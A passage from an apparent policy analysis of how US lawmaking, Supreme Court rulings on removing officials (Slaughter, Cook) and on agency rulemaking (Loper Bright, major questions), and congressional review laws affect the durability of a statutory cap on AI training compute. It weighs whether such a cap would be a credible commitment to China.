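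Reynolds notes that an administration could use the wider exception to have Congress quickly reject many actions it inherited. The act also bars an agency from issuing a rule "substantially the same" as one Congress has rejected, though no court had tested that ban when she wrote. If the ban stands, an AI commission might be unable to restore a rejected limit without a new law.

### Budget reconciliation

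Reconciliation begins with a budget resolution that instructs committees to change spending or taxes by set amounts. The Senate may debate the resulting bill for only 20 hours, so ending debate doesn't require 60 votes. Under the Byrd rule, a senator can object to any provision that has no effect on the budget, or whose effect is merely incidental to its purpose. Keeping the provision then takes 60 votes.

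A majority can disable a law while staying within those limits. In 2017 Republicans used a reconciliation bill to cut the penalty for going without health insurance to zero. The legal duty to have insurance remained, but there was no longer a fine for ignoring it. Congress might try the same with the fines for exceeding a training cap. That would be harder to justify, because the insurance penalty raised billions of dollars a year. Fines on a few labs might raise so little that the effect on the budget would seem incidental.

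In 2025 Republicans tried to use a reconciliation bill to block state regulation of AI for up to ten years. The parliamentarian let a version proceed under the Byrd rule once its sponsors had tied it to federal broadband money, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

A majority can also use reconciliation to provide money. In 2026 Republicans turned to it to fund immigration agencies whose regular budgets Democrats were blocking, according to KIOS. A majority that supported an AI commission could fund it the same way if a minority tried to block its budget.

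### The filibuster in December 2026

Ordinary bills still need 60 votes in the Senate. During the government shutdown of late 2025, Trump urged Senate Republicans to end the filibuster. They refused, although they held 53 seats and needed only 51 votes to end it (Mason, Slattery and Morgan, 2025, *Senate Republicans brush off Trump's push to end filibuster*). In The Spokesman-Review's *'Déjà vu all over again'*, Matt Glassman of Georgetown University suggests one reason: majorities like the rule too, because they can blame it when they fail to pass bills they never really wanted. If he is right, the filibuster protects a law least when a majority badly wants to repeal it.

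Chuck Schumer, who will lead the Democratic majority from January 2027, said on December 1 that his caucus would discuss abolishing or reforming the filibuster "at great length," according to The Korea Times' *Schumer defeats leftist challenge to lead US Senate Democrats* (2026). Democrats will have 56 seats and can lose five of their own votes, since a Republican Vice President would break ties. They may already have lost John Fetterman of Pennsylvania, who now supports keeping the rule, according to Cole's *Pence Lauds Thune For Saving The Filibuster*. Mesa thinks the question is unlikely to reach a decisive point before the 2028 election because Trump could veto most of what Democrats passed. Smith and Worcester's *Senate Democrats reelect Schumer as leader, turning back Van Hollen challenge* (2026) reports that Schumer has also named reconciliation as a way to act without Republicans,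 but those bills need Trump's signature too.

Senators Steve Daines, a Republican, and Jeff Merkley, a Democrat, have proposed a smaller change. They would generally keep the 60-vote threshold but let bipartisan bills that have cleared committee pass by a simple majority. Roll Call considers the plan unlikely to succeed soon. The change would make a bipartisan AI law easier to pass and easier to repeal if enough members of both parties turned against it.

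An AI law would be at greater risk from January 2029, when one party may control the presidency and both houses. If that party ended the filibuster, it would shrink what Krehbiel calls the gridlock interval, the range of existing policies that Congress cannot change. If senators are ranked from the one who wants the tightest cap to the one who wants the loosest, a President who wanted looser limits would then need senator 50's vote instead of senator 41's. A simple majority could loosen a cap that suited senator 45, which the present rule would protect.

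## Court rulings on which officials the President may fire

A President who lacks the votes to loosen an AI cap could try to replace the officials who administer it. For most of a century, Congress could guard against this by letting the President fire such officials only for cause. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* ended that protection at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, for reasons that would apply to most regulators. The same day, the Court kept the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank.

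### From Myers to Seila Law

The Constitution has no rule on removing federal officials apart from impeachment. The first major case began when President Woodrow Wilson fired Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate consent that an 1876 law required. Myers sued for his pay and lost in *Myers v. United States* (1926). Chief Justice William Howard Taft reasoned that a President must execute the laws through other people and so must be able to remove those he can no longer answer for.

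Nine years later the Court changed direction. Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission, without giving any of the reasons the law required. Humphrey soon died, and his executor sued for back pay. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. It held that the commission had no share of the executive power because its work was mainly "quasi-legislative" (filling in the details of laws) and "quasi-judicial" (deciding cases). Within weeks, the House added the same protection against firing to a bill creating the National Labor Relations Board. Congress later set up dozens of agencies this way.

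In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the Court upheld limits on firing an independent counsel, a prosecutor who investigated senior officials. It asked whether the limits kept the President from doing his constitutional job, a more lenient test than the one in *Humphrey's Executor*. But it conceded in a footnote that even the powers the Federal Trade Commission held in 1935 would now count as executive.

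Later rulings narrowed the protection. In *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010), the members of an accounting regulator had two layers of protection, because only another protected agency could remove them, and only for cause. The Court struck down the regulator's own layer. In *Seila Law* (2020), it struck down protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that Congress could solve the problem by turning the bureau into a commission with several members. Congress did not do so, and six years later Roberts wrote an opinion under which those commissioners would have lost their protection too.

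### The emergency orders of 2025

In his second term, Trump fired dozens of officials protected by statute, and members of at least eight agencies sued, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Trial judges followed *Humphrey's Executor* and ordered the government to reinstate some of them. The Supreme Court suspended those orders while the cases continued.

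In May 2025 the Court allowed Trump to keep Gwynne Wilcox off the labor board and Cathy Harris off the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees. The majority said the Federal Reserve was different because it was "uniquely structured" and "quasi-private." Justice Elena Kagan called this a "puzzle" because she thought the Federal Reserve's independence had the same constitutional basis as the labor board's (Axios, 2025, *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed*). In September the Court also kept Rebecca Slaughter off the trade commission, by six votes to three (Dwyer, 2025, *Supreme Court allows Trump firing of FTC commissioner*). It agreed to hear her case before the appeals court had ruled.

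These commissioners therefore lost their protection in practice about a year before the Court overruled the precedent that supported it. A rival that relied on such a precedent would have had little time to adjust.

### Trump v. Slaughter

Trump had fired Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the commission's two remaining Democrats, in March 2025. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, but did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. Six justices held that he could fire Slaughter for the reason he gave, and three dissented.

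Roberts based the ruling on Article II of the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to a single President and requires him to take care that the laws are faithfully executed. Roberts reasoned that the President needs officers to exercise this power on his behalf. If he could not dismiss them, they could use it against his wishes, and voters would not know whom to blame. Roberts found the same view in the first Congress, which assumed that the President could remove department heads when it created the first departments in 1789.

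The Court identified three of the trade commission's activities as executive: issuing rules with the force of law, investigating companies and deciding cases against them in-house, and suing in federal court on behalf of the United States. More broadly, Roberts wrote that an agency exercises executive power whenever it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties. He concluded that if anything remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the Court overruled it.

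Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, answered that nothing in the Constitution's text gives the President an unlimited power to remove officials. Parliament had often restricted the English king's removal power, and Congress had been creating commissions like this one since 1887, with the agreement of more than a dozen Presidents. She also argued that the 1789 debate settled only whether a President could remove department heads without Congress's permission, not whether Congress could limit his reasons for removing them.

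Roberts thought these were the same question, because Congress cannot limit a power that the Constitution gives the President. He also argued that long practice could not make an invalid arrangement valid, since the Court had struck down the legislative veto in 1983 after Congress had used it in nearly 300 provisions. Sotomayor's historical evidence suggests the founders were less united than Roberts claimed. But a rival assessing an American promise has to go by the Court's vote, which her side lost by three.

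*Slaughter* makes a commission much easier to override, which greatly lowers the quantity c in Lohmann's model. A new President can dismiss opposing commissioners on his first day instead of waiting for their terms to end, although the Senate must still confirm their replacements.

The majority did not decide whether Congress may protect from removal the judges of "non-Article III courts," such as the Tax Court, who lack the life tenure of ordinary federal judges. It also did not address inferior officers, the lower-ranking officials who work under an agency's head. Rulings from 1886 and 1988 allow Congress to protect some of them, but Roberts's reasoning fits poorly with those rulings because it requires an unbroken chain of responsibility from the lowest officer to the President. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the opinion's language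 was "exceptionally broad." The newspaper reported that the ruling could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees.

An AI regulator would depend on such employees to test models. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the ruling but wrote separately about its dangers, pointing to a 2026 regulation that removes ordinary job protection from tens of thousands more positions. A President might therefore keep the commissioners but replace the senior staff who advise them.

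### Trump v. Cook

The second case, *Trump v. Cook* (2026), arose from Trump's attempt in August 2025 to fire Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, over allegations of mortgage fraud. Five Supreme Court justices left her in office while her lawsuit continued. Roberts wrote the opinion, joined by Justice Brett Kavanaugh and the three *Slaughter* dissenters.

The Federal Reserve Act lets a President remove a governor "for cause" but does not define the term. The government argued that only the President could judge what counted, but the Court held that judges may review his decision. It also rejected both the government's definition, which covered almost any concern about a governor's conduct or fitness, and Cook's, which was limited to inefficiency, neglect, malfeasance or ineligibility. The Court instead required a "substantial threshold," since without one a President could use any mistake,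 however old, as a pretext. Whether alleged misconduct meets that threshold depends partly on how serious it is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties.

The Court ruled for Cook because Trump had not followed the required procedure, and it did not decide whether the allegations against her met this standard. When Congress gives an official a fixed term and allows removal only for cause, the President must explain the evidence, offer a way to respond and set a deadline before making a final decision. An exchange of documents may be enough. The government argued that Trump had given notice on social media and that Cook could have replied with a post. "That will not do," Roberts wrote, as Courthouse News reported. The Court also confirmed that a judge may keep a governor in office during the lawsuit if the governor is likely to win and meets the other usual conditions.

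Roberts defended the protection by citing the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816. The First Bank's directors answered only to private stockholders. The President appointed and could remove only five of the Second Bank's 25 directors. Roberts concluded that the founding generation had wanted to keep politics out of monetary policy and that the Federal Reserve continues their arrangement.

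Dissenters in both cases doubted that this exception fits with *Slaughter*. Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). Justice Clarence Thomas would have either left the question undecided or struck down the governors' protection too. Sotomayor, who supported the result in *Cook*, asked in her *Slaughter* dissent why the founders' reasons for independence should apply only to monetary policy. She noted that the Federal Reserve can also seek civil penalties of up to $1 million a day, the kind of power that led the Court to strike down the trade commission's protection.

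The history gives Roberts a reason to treat a central bank differently, but it explains much less well why the same officials keep their protection from being fired when they regulate private banks.

### A new AI commission

The Congressional Research Service infers from the two rulings that the Court may judge other agencies by whether the founders set up something similar and made it independent. If Congress created a commission to license large AI models, write safety rules, order labs to shut down dangerous systems and sue labs in federal court if they disobeyed, it would exercise all three powers that the Court called executive in *Slaughter*. Its members would therefore need an exception like the Federal Reserve's to stop the President from firing them at will.

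A precedent would be hard to find. The nearest founding-era body is perhaps the board that Congress created in 1790 to decide which inventions deserved patents. Its members were the Secretary of State, the Secretary of War and the Attorney General, all of whom the President could dismiss. Justice Sotomayor cited other early boards as examples of independence, including one that oversaw the Mint, but the majority found that the President could remove members from those boards too.

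Supporters of the commission could cite the purpose of the early banks. In *Cook*, Roberts describes how the revolutionary Congress had printed so much money that it needed to "tie its own hands," and how Alexander Hamilton feared that the mere suspicion of political control would ruin a national bank's credit. Beijing and the American labs would be in much the same position as the bank's creditors, because they too would have to trust a government that could gain by breaking its word. This is quite a good argument from purpose, but the Court based its exception on monetary policy and a line of actual banks.

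Even if all three *Slaughter* dissenters accepted the argument, it would need two more votes. Roberts and Kavanaugh are the most likely to provide them because only they joined the majority in both cases. But Kavanaugh defended the Federal Reserve's independence on the ground that the question was "long settled," which would not be true for a new commission.

If a commission enforced a deal with China, the President could also argue that its independence interfered with his diplomacy. Sotomayor herself accepted that courts could intervene if Congress stopped a President from carrying out his own duties in war or foreign affairs. Congress could give the job to the Federal Reserve instead, but that would invite a challenge to the new powers and perhaps to the Federal Reserve's existing protection from removal.

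If a court struck down the commissioners' protection from removal, the commission would probably keep its powers, since the Supreme Court has usually removed only the invalid clause. A licensing power that Congress created because it trusted an independent body could then pass to the President. He could pressure the commission to refuse a license to a lab that had criticized him. Gorsuch warned that a President who controls many regulators can use several of them to press a disfavored company. He added that Congress would probably need two-thirds of both houses to take the powers back, because the President would veto the bill.

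Congress could prepare for this by writing a fallback into the law. If the courts struck down the protection against removal, the power to license would lapse and a fixed cap would replace it. A 1985 deficit law had such a fallback, and Congress used it after the Supreme Court struck down the law's main procedure in 1986. The drawback is that only a new statute could adjust the cap.

### Insulation that may survive

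Congress can still make a commission harder to control without restricting dismissals. The Congressional Research Service lists several methods, most of which make it difficult for the commission to act. A commission that cannot act leaves an AI cap in place if labs need a license to train a model above a certain size, but not if they may train anything the commission has not forbidden.

**Supermajority votes with party balance.** Congress could limit each party to three of five commissioners and require four votes for any decision. The three members from the President's party would then need a vote from outside it, and they could not act if he fired the other two. The law would have to specify four votes, because a rule of four-fifths of the members in office would let those three act alone. Party balance without such a voting rule gives little protection. As Sotomayor pointed out, a President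 can defeat it by firing everyone from the other party, and Trump's dismissals left only Republicans on the Federal Trade Commission.

The main drawback is that the commission may be unable to decide anything. The Federal Election Commission has six members, needs four votes for most important decisions and often divides evenly between the parties. It could not act on most matters after it lost its quorum in 2025, when Trump removed one commissioner and two others left. An AI commission with this design could fail to license a safe model or to tighten its rules after an accident. Congress could make it easier to tighten rules by requiring only three votes to tighten a limit but four to loosen one, though the President's own appointees could then tighten limits to punish a lab.

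The rule might also face a constitutional challenge. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for agencies. But a President could argue that requiring a vote from the other party denies him the control that *Slaughter* guarantees. He might also obey the letter of the rule by nominating members of the other party who agree with him.

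**Quorum rules and Senate confirmation.** A quorum rule prevents a commission from acting with too few members present. It gives the Senate some influence because senators can refuse to confirm nominees until the President offers acceptable ones. The President can fill a vacant post in a department with an acting official, but he usually cannot do this on a commission. A Senate majority from the other party could therefore keep the President's nominees off an AI commission, but it could not stop him from firing the members already there. This protection would also weaken whenever the President's party controlled the Senate.

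Vacancies can last for years. The Merit Systems Protection Board had no quorum from January 2017 to March 2022, and about 3,800 appeals piled up. A President who opposed AI limits could fire commissioners until too few remained for a quorum. This would serve his purpose if labs were free to train unless the commission stopped them.

The commission would have to follow the usual procedures for changing an agency rule, and Congress could add others. These would also bind any new commissioners the President appointed, so they could not quietly drop a safety rule. But the same procedures would delay an urgent new limit, and they would do little if commissioners kept a rule but stopped enforcing it.

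Laws that set procedures for firing officials have a poor record of restraining presidents. The law requires a President to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before he removes an inspector general, an official who investigates waste and misconduct inside an agency. Trump ignored this requirement when he fired about 17 inspectors general in January 2025. A federal judge later found that he had broken the law but declined to reinstate those who had sued.

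Congress could delegate less by writing the cap into the statute and leaving the commission few choices. A hostile President would then have fewer decisions to influence, but the cap would be less flexible, as any fixed threshold is.

Congress could also create a body that only tests models and reports what it finds. *Slaughter* leaves room for independent agencies that assist Congress without exercising executive power, so the heads of this body might keep their protection from removal. They could warn that a model was dangerous but could not forbid it. If their finding automatically imposed a legal limit, the President could argue that they were executing the law. The Court used similar reasoning in 1986 against the 1985 deficit law, which let an official removable by Congress set spending cuts that the President had to carry out.

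### White House review

A President can also influence a commission without dismissing anyone. Since 1981 the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House office, has reviewed major rules from executive agencies before they take effect. Presidents generally left independent commissions out of this review until February 2025, when Trump extended it to many of them by executive order. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. It also requires agency staff to follow the President's and the Attorney General's interpretations of the law.

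Before *Slaughter*, protected commissioners could have refused to cooperate and challenged their dismissal. The President can now fire them for refusing. A later President could revoke the order, but any successor could restore it as easily.

The review would let the White House delay or weaken an AI commission's proposal for a tighter cap before the public saw a draft. The commissioners might give way before the President fired anyone, as the official in Lohmann's model concedes enough to avoid an override.

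## Court rulings on how far agencies may make rules

A court could strike down a commission's training cap even if the commission kept its members and resisted the White House. A lab could sue under the Administrative Procedure Act and argue that Congress never gave the commission power to impose the cap. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has made that argument much easier to win, partly reasoning that the law should not change with each election.

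### From Chevron to Loper Bright

For 40 years, judges reviewed agencies' readings of statutes with a two-step test from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). A judge first asked whether Congress had settled the precise question. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any permissible reading by the agency, even if another seemed better. In *Chevron*, the Clean Air Act required permits for new or modified "stationary sources" of pollution, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let a whole factory count as one source. A company could then replace a dirty machine without a permit if it cut emissions elsewhere in the plant. The EPA won because the Act did not settle what counted as a source and the agency's reading was permissible.

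*What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* (Bullock 2024) gives a simpler example. The Department of Energy could set efficiency standards for "small electric motors," and it applied them to motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers objected that a motor above one horsepower was not small. The court ruled for the department because it found the phrase ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable.

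The Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended the *Chevron* test in a dispute over a rule that made herring boats pay for onboard observers. Chief Justice Roberts relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which tells courts to decide "all relevant questions of law." Judges must now decide for themselves which reading of a statute is best, and no other reading is permissible. They may draw on an agency's expertise, especially if it has held the same view since Congress passed the law, but they don't have to agree with it.

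Congress can still give an agency latitude in a statute by expressly letting the agency define a term or by using a word that calls for judgment, such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". Courts then decide how far that power extends and whether the agency gave good reasons, but leave the choice of policy to the agency.

Justice Kagan argued in dissent that Congress cannot foresee every gap in a law and would usually want experts to fill them. At oral argument she had used AI as her example, saying "we don't even know what the questions are about AI," according to Tech Policy Press' *The End of Chevron Deference Risks Stifling AI Regulation*. Bullock expected AI rules based on older statutes to become easier to challenge, because laws that predate a technology are full of gaps. The Federal Trade Commission's power over "unfair or deceptive acts or practices," for instance, dates from 1938. The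 commission could plausibly use it against deceptive AI advertising, but using it to cap training runs would stretch the wording much further.

### Major questions

An agency also needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of vast economic or political significance, a rule known as the major questions doctrine. The Court applied it in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to a 2015 plan to cut carbon emissions from power plants. The Clean Air Act let the EPA base its limits on the "best system of emission reduction." The agency had usually taken this to mean cleaner equipment at each plant, but in 2015 it also counted shifting electricity production from coal to gas, wind and solar. Six justices held that Congress had not clearly given the agency power to reshape the nation's electricity supply. They noted that the agency had found this power in a little-used provision, and that Congress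 had repeatedly declined to pass a similar program.

A training cap based on a general statute would have much the same weaknesses. It would affect an enormous industry, and the agency would be using an old law in a new way after Congress had considered AI bills without passing them.

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court considered the major questions doctrine in a case about a President's own decisions. Trump had imposed tariffs on imports from nearly every country, at one point reaching 145% on most Chinese goods. He relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a President "regulate" importation during an emergency. Six justices held that this power did not include tariffs. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026), Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett relied partly on the doctrine,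 while Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought ordinary interpretation was enough. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissented.

The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, counted four opinions that embraced the doctrine in different ways, so the split does not mean that the doctrine is losing support. Much of the disagreement was about foreign affairs, where Kavanaugh would not apply it. Roberts rejected that exception for tariffs because the Constitution gives Congress alone the power to impose them in peacetime, but he left the question open for other powers. He also refused to make an exception for emergency laws.

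A President who used an emergency law to cap training runs at American labs would therefore be vulnerable to a court challenge. If the cap carried out a deal with China, he could defend it as a matter of foreign affairs, and some justices might agree. But the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate domestic commerce, so Roberts's reasoning about tariffs could also apply to the cap. Export controls on chips are legally more secure because a 2018 law expressly authorizes them and exempts them from most lawsuits under the Administrative Procedure Act. That exemption also makes it difficult to challenge a President who loosens them.

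The doctrine can also protect a restriction. In 2023 the Court refused to read a power to "waive or modify" student-aid rules as a power to cancel $430 billion in debt. If a President tried to abolish an AI cap that Congress had only let him "modify", challengers could cite that ruling. But they would need a plaintiff harmed by the change, and a looser cap might not harm anyone who could prove it.

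### When a court fixes what a law means

Roberts argued that *Chevron* made the law unstable because it let an agency "change positions as much as it likes" whenever a statute was ambiguous. Gorsuch gave the example of broadband internet, where the Federal Communications Commission adopted one approach under George W. Bush, replaced it under Obama and replaced it again under Trump. Biden's officials then set out to reverse course once more. Appeals courts upheld each of the earlier orders at least in large part, according to *Applying Loper Bright, Sixth Circuit Sets Aside FCC's Net Neutrality Rules*, a summary by the law firm Nelson Mullins.

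In January 2025 three appeals judges applied the new test and unanimously struck down Biden's rules, which would have restored net neutrality. They held that the best reading of the Communications Act did not allow the FCC to regulate internet service as a telecommunications service (Davis Wright Tremaine, *6th Circuit Invalidates FCC's 2024 Network Neutrality Order*, 2025). *Loper Bright*, they wrote, let them "end the FCC's vacillations" (quoted in Brownstein, *Sixth Circuit Blocks Net Neutrality*). Unless another court disagrees, a future commission that wants those rules back will need a new statute.

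A court's fixed reading of a law can also protect an agency's rule. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* describes how an appeals court accepted an EPA rule on pollution permits as the best reading of the law. The foundation, which campaigned against *Chevron*, thinks this may spare companies from "regulatory whiplash" if the EPA's preferences change.

These rulings still do more to block limits on AI than to preserve them. No later administration can use a power that a court has decided the agency lacks, but it can usually decline to use one that the court has upheld. A fixed reading of the statute would therefore reassure a rival most if Congress had written that the regulator "must" limit training runs, since a court could then hold that the duty was mandatory.

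An administration can try to bind its successors by seeking a court ruling that narrows an agency's authority. On February 12, 2026, the EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, along with the vehicle standards based on it (Georgetown Law's *From Massachusetts to Major Questions*). It argued that the Clean Air Act covers only pollution that harms people near its source. The goal appears to be to prevent future Democratic administrations from regulating these gases under the act, according to E&E News' *EPA endangerment repeal could expose industry to legal blowback*. If the Supreme Court fully accepts the EPA's arguments, no later administration could limit greenhouse gases from vehicles under the section of the act used for the repealed standards, according to the Salata Institute's *The Legal Reasoning Behind the Endangerment Rescission*.

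Opponents had challenged the repeal in a federal appeals court by April, according to *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts* (Chemnick, 2026). They can cite a 2007 Supreme Court ruling that greenhouse gases are pollutants under the act. Roberts also wrote in *Loper Bright* that earlier decisions upholding particular agency actions under *Chevron* remain binding. But *A New Age Dawns on First Street* (Mulvey and Pepson, 2026) says it is still an open question which decisions this protects. Mulvey was one of the lawyers who won *Loper Bright*.

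A President who opposed an AI cap could copy the EPA's approach. His appointees could repeal the cap and claim that the statute had never allowed it. If the courts agreed, his successor could not restore the cap without a new law from Congress.

### Late lawsuits, juries and delegated power

Companies can now challenge some federal rules long after an agency issues them. In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), a North Dakota truck stop that opened in 2018 sued over a 2011 Federal Reserve rule on debit-card fees. The Court held 6–3 that the usual six-year deadline starts when the rule first injures the plaintiff. A newly founded lab could therefore challenge an AI rule that older labs had followed for a decade. Congress can prevent this by setting a deadline that runs from the rule's publication, as it has for many other agencies.

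*SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) restricts how agencies punish violations. After a proceeding before its own judge, the Securities and Exchange Commission had fined a hedge-fund manager, George Jarkesy, $300,000 for fraud. The Supreme Court held that he had a right to a jury because the claim closely resembled fraud suits that ordinary courts had long heard. An agency might still be able to fine a developer for exceeding a training cap without a jury, since that claim has no such close parallel and the Court treated as different a 1977 case that allowed an agency to impose workplace-safety penalties without one. An AI regulator could avoid the uncertainty by seeking its fines in federal court, though this would be slower. It could also rely more on refusing licenses, since a refusal is not a fine.

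The Constitution still lets Congress delegate broad power to agencies. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), opponents of a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service argued that Congress had handed its taxing power to the Federal Communications Commission. Six justices disagreed. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and they found one in the requirement that the charges be "sufficient" to support the service, which sets both a minimum and a maximum. The Court has not struck down a federal statute for delegating too much to an agency since 1935. An AI law with a stated purpose and some limits should therefore survive a similar challenge, although the three dissenting justices would demand more.

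### The Congressional Review Act

Congress can also cancel a rule that would survive in court. The Congressional Review Act gives both houses roughly 60 working days to reject a new rule after an agency sends it to them, and senators can't filibuster the resolution. If the session ends too soon, the next Congress gets a new period, which in early 2025 let Republicans target rules dating back to August 2024. The Senate also stretched the procedure in 2025 to cover California's vehicle standards.

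The President can veto the resolution, and will normally do so to protect his own administration's rules. The act is therefore most useful when one party has just taken control of the presidency and both houses. Congress had used it successfully only once before 2017. Republicans canceled 15 rules that year, Democrats canceled three in 2021, and Republicans canceled more than a dozen in 2025.

The act's ban on reissuing substantially the same rule can conflict with an earlier law requiring the agency to make a rule. A 2010 law required the Securities and Exchange Commission to make oil and mining companies disclose their payments to governments. Congress canceled the commission's rule in February 2017 but left the 2010 law's requirement in place, so the commission had to write a different rule. It adopted a weaker one in December 2020.

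The act therefore makes an AI limit easier to cancel than to restore, since 51 senators can help to cancel it but restoring it would usually take 60. If the canceled rule had loosened a restriction, the act instead makes the restriction durable. In 2021 Democrats restored methane limits on parts of the oil and gas industry by canceling a 2020 rule that had removed them. If an AI commission loosened a cap shortly before an election, a new Congress could restore the cap and forbid a repeat.

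A commission that wanted a new limit to last would have to finish it by about early summer of an election year. Congress could also exempt the commission's rules from the act, as it did for the Federal Reserve's rules on monetary policy. The act does not apply to a cap set by statute, because such a cap is not an agency rule.

### Two ways to write a power over training runs

Suppose Congress wants to limit the computation that labs use for training, measured in arithmetic operations. It might write a broad clause:

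> The Secretary of Commerce may issue such rules as are appropriate to ensure the safe development of artificial intelligence.

Or it might write a narrower one, with numbers chosen here only for illustration:

> No person may use more than 10²⁷ operations to train a model without a license from the Commission. The Commission may by rule define "operation" and "train." After publishing evidence that safety requires or permits a change, it may move the threshold to any level between 10²⁶ and 10²⁸.

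The broad clause would probably support modest rules, such as a duty to report accidents, because Roberts gave "appropriate" as an example of a word that grants discretion. A court would probably strike down a cap that cost the industry billions of dollars. In 2022 the Court blocked a vaccine-or-test rule covering 84 million workers, even though the statute required the agency to ensure "safe and healthful working conditions." A court would probably find the AI clause no clearer. If the cap survived, the next Secretary could repeal it as no longer appropriate, provided he gave adequate reasons.

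The narrower clause would make clear that Congress meant to limit training runs. It resembles the tariff laws that Roberts cited in *Learning Resources* as examples of clear delegation. One limits a President to a 15% tariff for 150 days, and others require an investigation first. A lawsuit over the AI threshold would mostly concern whether the commission had stayed within the range and had evidence for its choice. A commission hostile to the cap could raise the threshold to 10²⁸ operations but could not remove it.

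Bullock suggests a third wording, in which Congress gives the Department of Commerce express discretion to define "frontier model." This would help a new rule survive in court, but it would do less to reassure a rival, because a later Secretary might define the term so narrowly that it covered almost nothing. The fixed range prevents this, but if labs learned to build dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the commission could not lower the threshold far enough without a new law.

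## The record of laws that limit what a President may lift or leave unenforced

Congress could write an AI cap into law and let the President loosen it only after Congress has had a chance to object. Congress has used this approach for decades with sanctions, arms sales and trade. How much such a law restrains a President depends largely on what happens if Congress does nothing.

### INS v. Chadha and the votes needed to stop a President

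For about 50 years Congress often delegated a power to the executive branch but let one or both houses cancel a particular use of it. The President could not veto such a cancellation, which was known as a legislative veto. In 1974 an immigration judge let Jagdish Rai Chadha, a Kenyan-born student who had overstayed his visa, stay in the United States because deportation would cause him extreme hardship. The House overruled that decision the next year without a recorded vote.

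In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that the House could not do this. Its vote had changed Chadha's legal rights, so it was an act of lawmaking, which requires approval by both houses and a chance for the President to veto. Justice Byron White objected in dissent that Congress would now have to write impossibly detailed laws or hand over power without keeping control over its use.

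Congress replaced many legislative vetoes with the joint resolution of disapproval, a measure by which both houses reject a presidential action. The President can veto it, and an override needs 67 senators and 290 representatives, so 34 senators can sustain the veto even if every other member of Congress opposes it. In 1986 both houses voted by large margins to stop Ronald Reagan from selling missiles to Saudi Arabia. Reagan vetoed the resolution, and the Senate failed to override him by one vote, 66 to 34. He had dropped shoulder-fired Stinger missiles from the sale to win enough support, so congressional review did change the deal.

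Requiring a joint resolution of approval reverses the burden, because the President cannot act until both houses pass one. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, suggested in a 1984 lecture that Congress could use such a rule to recover much of the power it had lost in *Chadha*. Either house can stop the President by not voting. This is constitutional because he has no power to act until a new law gives it to him.

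| Rule in the statute | If Congress does nothing | Votes that can stop the President |
|---|---|---|
| Disapproval | He may act after a waiting period | Two-thirds of both houses, if he vetoes the resolution |
| Approval, with a filibuster allowed | The restriction stays | 41 senators, or a majority of the House |
| Approval, with no filibuster | The restriction stays | A majority of either house |

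### The Iran review law of 2015

In early 2015 Barack Obama was negotiating a deal under which Iran would limit its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. Existing laws let him waive many of those sanctions without a vote. Congress responded with the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, which passed the Senate 98–1 and the House 400–25. It set out these steps:

1. The President had to send Congress the whole agreement, including annexes, within five days of reaching it.
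2. Congress had 30 days to review it, or 60 if the text arrived between July 10 and September 7, a period that includes the summer recess.
3. During the review, the President could not waive or reduce sanctions that Congress had imposed by statute.
4. If both houses passed a resolution of disapproval, this freeze continued for 12 days while he considered it, and for 10 days after any veto.
5. If the resolution became law, he could not grant the relief. Otherwise he could.

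Obama submitted the deal on July 19, so the review lasted until September 17. The act did not protect the resolution of disapproval from a filibuster. The vote to end debate on September 10 was 58 to 42, two short of the 60 needed. Two more attempts failed the following week, and Obama did not have to veto the resolution.

The day after the first Senate vote, the House rejected a bill to approve the deal by 269 votes to 162. If the 2015 law had required Congress to approve the deal, the same Congress that let it proceed would probably have stopped it, although some members might have voted differently if their votes had been decisive.

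The act protected the sanctions but did little to protect the American promise to lift them. A President could reimpose them without a vote, as Trump did when he left the deal in 2018. Beijing would likewise have to check whether an AI law made an agreement hard to abandon, since it might only make one hard to enter.

### Section 216 of the 2017 sanctions law

In 2017, many members of Congress feared that Trump would lift the sanctions Obama had imposed on Russia over its attack on Ukraine and its interference in the 2016 election. The Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act (CAATSA) wrote Obama's orders into law. It passed the House 419–3 and the Senate 98–2, far more than enough to override a veto.

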